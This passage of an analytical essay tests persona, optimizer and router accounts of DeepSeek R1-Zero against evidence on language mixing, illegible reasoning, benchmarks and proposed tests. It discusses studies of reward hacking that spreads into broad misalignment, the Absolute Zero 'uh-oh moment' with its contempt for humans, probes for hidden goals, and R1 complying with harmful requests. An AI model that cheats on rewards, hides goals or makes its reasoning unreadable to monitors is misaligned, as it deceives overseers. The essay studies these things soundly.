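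These figures limit how much mixing could have helped R1-Zero on this test. Blocking English words can't change a greedy answer that contains none. On the Chinese questions, blocking them could lower R1-Zero's score by at most 10.9 points, and only if every mixed answer was right and became wrong. If R1-Zero lost answers in the same proportion to its mixing as QwQ-32B-Preview did, its score would fall by about 0.8 points. On the English questions, it would lose nothing.

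Mixing could still matter more on harder problems or when the model samples randomly. It could also have helped during training by leading R1-Zero to solutions that it later learned to write in one language. Since DeepSeek has released R1-Zero, researchers could test the first two possibilities by repeating the experiment on R1-Zero itself with random sampling.

### Gibberish and faulty servers

Mixed-language reasoning is still made of meaningful words. If a model reasoned in apparent nonsense and got the right answers, that would be better evidence of a private notation, which the optimizer view allows and a human-like character would have little reason to use. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, reported apparently nonsensical reasoning from R1 and also studied R1-Zero.

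The R1 result depended heavily on which company was running the model. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reports in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that he had used R1 a great deal and usually found its reasoning fluent. He suspected that some companies had configured it badly, which can make a model lapse into what he calls "token soup" in both its reasoning and its final answers. He reran Jozdien's code on 100 difficult science questions, changing only the company that ran R1, from Targon to Novita. GPT-4o again scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

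| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Highest-scoring answers (7 or more) | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish disappeared and the model made fewer mistakes. On the questions with the least legible reasoning in the original data, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If R1 had needed the strange text to reason well, losing it should have made the answers worse.

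Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that badly configured servers had contaminated the results. He added that illegible text might still help a model somewhat, even if legible text would help it more. His paper had sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, though the two were correlated on many individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others. A stricter test would stop the model when its text becomes illegible and make it answer at once. nostalgebraist suspects the model would do about as well, but didn't try this.

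He had also doubted the paper's findings about R1-Zero, but he reran only R1. His rerun therefore doesn't refute the R1-Zero results, though they need the same check before anyone uses them as evidence of a private language. ARC Prize's tests found little or no incoherence in R1-Zero, which gives some reason to expect that a rerun would find its reasoning readable.

Faulty servers can't explain every case, because reinforcement learning can produce nonsense too. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics while varying several settings. Some runs, especially those with a high sampling temperature, produced very accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. DeepSeek also found that high temperatures led to incoherent text in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, so it lowered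 the temperature from 1 to 0.7.

Drift could plausibly explain such tokens. At a high temperature, a model often writes unlikely tokens by chance. If it still reaches the right answer, GRPO rewards those tokens along with the rest of the response. When the tokens make no difference to the answer, this effect should cancel out on average, but it won't cancel exactly in a finite run. A reward for right answers also doesn't push the model back toward clean text. The KL penalty did little to prevent drift in R1-Zero because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model.

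### Whether a character's thoughts should be readable

Unreadable reasoning would count against the simulacrum view only if that view predicts readable reasoning. Marks and colleagues say this depends on whether a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking, which is still unsettled. The answer matters for safety because developers couldn't check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble if it were in a private language.

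R1-Zero's template presents the reasoning as the Assistant's thinking, but 10,400 steps of training on the reward could have changed how the model used the space between the tags. The template therefore doesn't establish how the model used that space by the end of training.

Even if R1-Zero treated its reasoning as a character's thoughts, those thoughts needn't be tidy. People write rough work for themselves in abbreviations and fragments, and bilingual people may use both languages. Li and colleagues point out that mixed-language writing is fairly rare in pretraining text, since people mix languages more in speech, but it does occur. A base model could easily have learned to simulate a Chinese mathematician who switches to English for a few lines. Pages of unreadable tokens would be much harder to explain this way.

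DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". However, DeepSeek-V3 could translate selected samples of that reasoning into a single language, and people could check the results. This would be difficult if the samples depended on a private notation. But DeepSeek had already discarded the solutions it found unreadable, which weakens this evidence.

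### Useful switching without an agent

The best-supported explanation for which languages R1-Zero mixed is that it inherited them from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained mainly on those languages and already switched between them. The mixing most likely persisted in mathematics through drift, since DeepSeek's small experiment found that suppressing it did not hurt performance, and R1-Zero rarely mixed languages under greedy decoding. Mixing may still have helped with Chinese questions about material that the base model had learned better in English, and perhaps with programming.

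Even if mixing languages did help, that wouldn't necessarily show that the model is an agent choosing how to reach a goal. When answers with English in them are right more often, GRPO makes English more likely, just as it made Python code more common in Qwen's answers. The model doesn't need to represent the reward or prefer one outcome to another. Li and colleagues call mixing a "deliberate strategy", and *Cross-lingual Collapse* describes a model that "strategically" chooses English to increase its reward, but their results can be explained without such a choice.

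Useful switching also fits the simulacrum view, because a bilingual character might use whichever language makes a problem easier, as bilingual people do. It fits the router view if training taught the model when to change languages. It would be evidence for an optimizer with no character only if it served an aim that none of the simulated writers had, and nearly all of them would want to get the right answer to a mathematics problem.

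## How R1-Zero behaves outside the problems it was trained on

If R1-Zero were playing a stable character, someone who had read its algebra should be able to guess something about how it would write a letter or respond to an insult. DeepSeek published a few facts about R1-Zero's manner, along with its scores on everyday requests. For most tests that would directly show whether it plays such a character, the available results come from other models.

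### Pronouns and bare answers

R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that DeepSeek engineered R1's vivid style. R1's use of "I" is therefore evidence about its cold-start examples and only weak evidence about what reward produces.

In the "aha moment" passage, an intermediate version of R1-Zero mixes pronouns, writing "we" once and "I" twice. A mathematical author might well do the same, using "we" for steps the reader can follow and "I" for a personal decision. DeepSeek doesn't report how often R1-Zero or DeepSeek-V3-Base uses each pronoun. If the base model writes "we" in its solutions as often as R1-Zero does, reward did not change this habit.

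When DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's solutions to make the cold-start examples, the part after the reasoning contained only the final answer, so DeepSeek had a language model write a readable solution from the reasoning. A textbook author would normally explain the result, so the bare answers count slightly against the idea that R1-Zero was playing one. They are what one would expect from a model that writes only what is required to pass a checker. However, the template also told the Assistant to reason first and then provide the answer, and a character who followed that instruction literally would also give just the answer after the reasoning.

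### Scores on everyday requests

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, R1 and the intermediate models on three measures of how well a model handles ordinary requests. IF-Eval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and its strict score counts a response only if it follows all of them. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a language model to compare each response to an open-ended request with another model's response. Of the intermediate models, R1-Dev1 is the model after fine-tuning on the cold-start examples, and R1-Dev2 is that model after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples produced R1-Dev3.

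| Test | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 | R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero scored low on the first three tests because it was bad at giving people what they had asked for, not because it lacked knowledge. It answered 30.3% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 30.1% for R1, and 75.8% of GPQA's science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1.

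DeepSeek trained R1-Dev1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. R1-Dev1 closed 68% of the gap between R1-Zero and R1 on IF-Eval, 60% on ArenaHard and 40% on AlpacaEval. It scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but it had none of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, so the lower score doesn't show that giving a model a persona makes it worse at mathematics. The final R1, which had the most persona shaping, scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME.

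The step from R1-Dev1 to R1-Dev2 tells us more about outcome reward. In this step, DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning problems, with the added reward for keeping to one language. Its AIME score rose by 15 points, while IF-Eval rose by 0.3, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concludes that such training has limited influence on tests of user preference. In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness during the final 400 of 1,700 steps. AlpacaEval then rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7.

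This suggests that R1-Zero handled requests badly because nobody had trained it to handle them, which is also DeepSeek's explanation. Reward may have made R1-Zero worse at handling requests than its base model, but DeepSeek's table has no scores for DeepSeek-V3-Base, so we can't check.

The scores are very weak evidence about character. R1-Zero could lose a comparison because it treated a request for advice as a problem with a one-line answer, as the optimizer view predicts. It could also lose because it was playing a terse textbook author, or because it switched to checking for errors halfway through a letter. The output format might matter too, since a bare answer would lose to almost any other response if the judge read only the text after the reasoning.

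An average win rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A rate of about 25% could come from a model that has a one-in-four chance on every request, or from one that always wins on a quarter of requests and always loses on the rest. Someone would have to read the responses side by side to judge whether they seem to come from the same sort of writer.

### Names, refusals and stated goals

Few published tests seem to cover R1-Zero's self-description, refusals, values or free conversation. R1 has had more attention. *A Conversation on Consciousness with DeepSeek-R1* (Shanahan, 2025) contains the full transcript of a long conversation about Descartes, Buddhism and whether R1 was conscious, which Shanahan had with the model a few days after its release. We can't infer R1-Zero's behavior from this transcript, because DeepSeek had trained R1 on examples of how to talk about itself.

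The same problem affects tests of refusal. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gave R1 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. R1 responded harmfully to 58.8% of the requests for misinformation, and in some categories, such as chemical and biological weapons, it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek had used a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 labeled examples, in the last stage of R1's training. R1-Zero's refusals would be more interesting, since nobody trained it to refuse anything. If it turned down a request for a weapon, the refusal would presumably have come from the pretraining text, perhaps from chatbot answers on web pages. It would then be a trait the reward didn't select, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the simulacrum view.

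A tester could also ask R1-Zero who it is. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes an informal survey in which 36 of 102 models named a different model at least once. DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT. *Who do LLMs self identify as* attributes such answers partly to descriptions of AI assistants in pretraining text, and mentions a common explanation for DeepSeek-V3's answer, which is that it was trained on another company's outputs. R1-Zero has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so it might give the same name. This would show what the base model associates with an assistant, but R1-Zero could write "ChatGPT" without sharing any of ChatGPT's other traits.

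Asking R1-Zero about its goals would be even less reliable. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the start of a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model wrote this because it was a plausible secret for an AI character to have. If R1-Zero confessed to a hidden goal, the first explanation to consider would be that it was imitating science fiction.

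### Continuing text outside a dialogue

Two of the tests that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude don't depend on a model's descriptions of itself. Anyone with enough hardware could run both on R1-Zero, because DeepSeek has released its parameters.

In the first test, the tester leaves out the dialogue format and lets the model continue a piece of text, as Marks and colleagues did with the request for a poem about cats. With R1-Zero, the tester would replace DeepSeek's template with the start of a recipe, a forum quarrel or a diary entry.

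On the simulacrum view, R1-Zero should continue a recipe as a recipe, because the problem-solving character is tied to the template and a different text should elicit a different character. A strong optimizer might treat the recipe as a problem, perhaps calculating the quantities and putting a number in a box. A router would write like some character throughout, but might interrupt a diary entry to check a date.

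A boxed number in a recipe wouldn't prove that R1-Zero was aiming to solve something, because some of its training habits could spread to other text without any aim behind them. R1-Zero wrote all its training answers after the same template, and the parameters that produced them also produce its recipes. To distinguish a habit from an aim, a tester would need to compare situations where the behavior helps the model reach an answer with situations where it doesn't. A mere habit should appear about as often in both, whereas an aim should show up mostly where there is something to solve.

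For comparison, DeepSeek-V3-Base would have to continue the same texts. A tester could also give R1-Zero competition problems without a template, repeating an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which DeepSeek-V3-Base answered less often than other base models. If R1-Zero nearly always answered, reward would have made it a problem solver even without the template. The tester would then need to find out whether it also solved problems that nobody had posed.

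Another way to get a model out of character is to ask it to repeat one word many times. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that AI assistants asked to do this can eventually lapse into text resembling their pretraining data. They interpret this as the Assistant breaking down and the model going back to producing plausible text. If R1-Zero also lapsed into text like web pages, that would be modest evidence that there was no other agent behind the solver.

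### The coin flip

The second test, the coin flip, measures preferences in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which heads led to a harmless problem about dice and tails led to a request for help with a poisoning. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

Marks and colleagues checked this on 50 versions of the message. They paired each of five tasks that Claude likes with each of five that it dislikes, and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped. The swap cancels out any general tendency to write "heads". A model that writes "heads" 60% of the time regardless of the tasks would choose the preferred task 60% of the time when heads leads to it and 40% when tails does, which averages to 50%. With this control, Claude still leaned toward the tasks it likes.

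As an alternative to a shoggoth or leaking traits, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

Anthropic knew from earlier tests which tasks Claude prefers, but a tester would have to guess R1-Zero's preferences. The tester could reasonably have one side of the coin lead to a competition problem with a definite answer and the other to a letter of condolence, which no program can mark. If reward gave R1-Zero a lasting aim of producing right answers, it should favor the side that leads to the competition problem. On the simulacrum view, the person flipping the coin is a separate character with no stake in which task comes next, so R1-Zero should do about the same as DeepSeek-V3-Base. The router view also predicts no lean, because a rule for when to switch between solving and checking wouldn't affect the coin flip.

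R1-Zero had no trained Assistant whose preferences could leak, but the solver in its answers might have preferences of its own. The tester could check for this by having a different character flip the coin, such as a poet who dreads mathematics and should, if anything, hope for the letter. If R1-Zero still leaned toward the competition problem, the preference wouldn't be the poet's. It could be an optimizer's, or it could be a solver's taste that had spread to every character, a possibility Marks and colleagues allow for. An even result would be evidence against a lasting aim, but R1-Zero could still have an aim that begins when a question arrives and ends with the answer.

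### Cheating and what it implies about a character

Other models provide more evidence about how training changes character. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in much broader ways. The finding resembles that of the insecure-code experiments, except that this model learned its bad behavior through reward.

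The persona selection model can explain why training a model to cheat could also make it behave badly where there is no score to gain. Someone who cheats on a test is more likely than most people to be dishonest in other ways, so strengthening the cheating also strengthens a dishonest character. If training instead produced machinery that only pursued a high score, that would explain cheating on new tasks, but it wouldn't easily explain the other bad behavior.

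Inoculation prompting supports the explanation. When researchers trained models on the same examples of insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, the models no longer became broadly misaligned. The request makes the same code evidence of following instructions rather than of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

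If reward acts on character in this way, its effect on R1-Zero depended on which kinds of writer are more likely to produce right answers. Kind and cruel people are about equally likely to get a sum right, so rewarding millions of correct sums should leave the balance between them unchanged. But suppose patient writers are just 0.1% more likely than impatient ones to produce each rewarded answer. If training worked exactly like Bayesian updating on independent answers, 10,000 of them would multiply the odds of a patient writer by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. Real training is much messier, but the example shows how reward could give R1-Zero a distinct temperament without changing the morals it acquired in pretraining.

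### The "uh-oh moment"

The closest case to R1-Zero comes from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used zero RL to train models on programming puzzles they made up themselves. The same model wrote and solved the puzzles, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The prompts used DeepSeek's template. The solver earned a reward for being right. The puzzle writer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never solved the puzzle. A puzzle solved in two of eight tries would earn 0.75, and one solved in six of eight would earn 0.25.

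At step 132, a version trained from Llama-3.1-8B began a puzzle by planning an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function". Its stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report that the model occasionally produced other worrying reasoning.

Much of this sinister-sounding passage follows from the instructions, which asked for a creative puzzle that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning", to be given to a "test subject" as an I.Q. test. The reward also favored puzzles that the solver usually gets wrong. But neither the instructions nor the reward called for the boasting, the contempt for humans, or the mention of a model named "Snippi" that the puzzle should keep guessing. Those details suggest a character, and the passage reads like the work of a vain puzzle setter, or perhaps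 a villain in a story about AI.

This is suggestive evidence that reward can act through a persona even when training starts from a base model, but it is a single passage. The model had written roughly 25,000 puzzle proposals by then, at 192 per training step. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often Llama-3.1-8B would have written something similar before training. If it did so just as often, the boast came from the instructions and pretraining, not from reward.

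In a forum discussion of *Absolute Zero*, posted under the same title, a commenter described how such training could lead to something worse, broad misalignment. The puzzle writer might learn that the solver does badly on problems it finds distasteful, such as those that involve hacking. It would then pose more of them, and the solver would learn to overcome its qualms. This mechanism requires a solver with qualms. A base model can write as a person who has them, but it hasn't been trained to keep them from one document to the next.

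Evidence from assistants is difficult to apply to R1-Zero, mainly because the models started with different characters. GPT-4o, for example, already had a trained Assistant character with standards of conduct, so training on bad behavior could turn it into a recognizably bad assistant. R1-Zero had only the thin character suggested by its template. It also had few opportunities to cheat, so its reward could do little to make it a cheat.

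### Reflexes that belong to no character

Some observations of newer models are evidence against the persona explanation. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that the characters of AI assistants seem to be getting less coherent as the models get more capable. He roughly defines coherence as how well a simple mental picture of the assistant predicts what it will do. His examples include coding assistants that can explain why duplicated code is bad and then duplicate it anyway. He suspects that training rewards code that works within a single session, so the model never learns from the trouble that messy code causes later.

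He had expected outcome reward to make models pursue reward consistently everywhere. He instead sees what looks more like a collection of reflexes, triggered by situations that resemble training, alongside a character who wouldn't endorse them. This is evidence against the idea that reward only selects personas, but it doesn't support the masked shoggoth view either. nostalgebraist writes that there is no evidence of a stable layer of goals beneath the personas. The router view comes closer to fitting what he sees, though a router's reflexes would still have to take the form of some character's behavior.

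These are one experienced user's impressions, as he says in his title. In the discussion afterward, he said that he sees the phenomenon in R1 but not in DeepSeek-V3, and that he considers outcome reward the main difference between them. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek trained the two models in ways that were entangled and complicated.

R1-Zero would make a better comparison than DeepSeek-V3 because it was trained with outcome reward but without assistant training. If R1's incoherence comes from a conflict between these two kinds of training, R1-Zero should behave more predictably from one task to the next than R1. If outcome reward directly produces R1's reflexes, R1-Zero should have them too, and they may be easier to see without assistant training to mask them.
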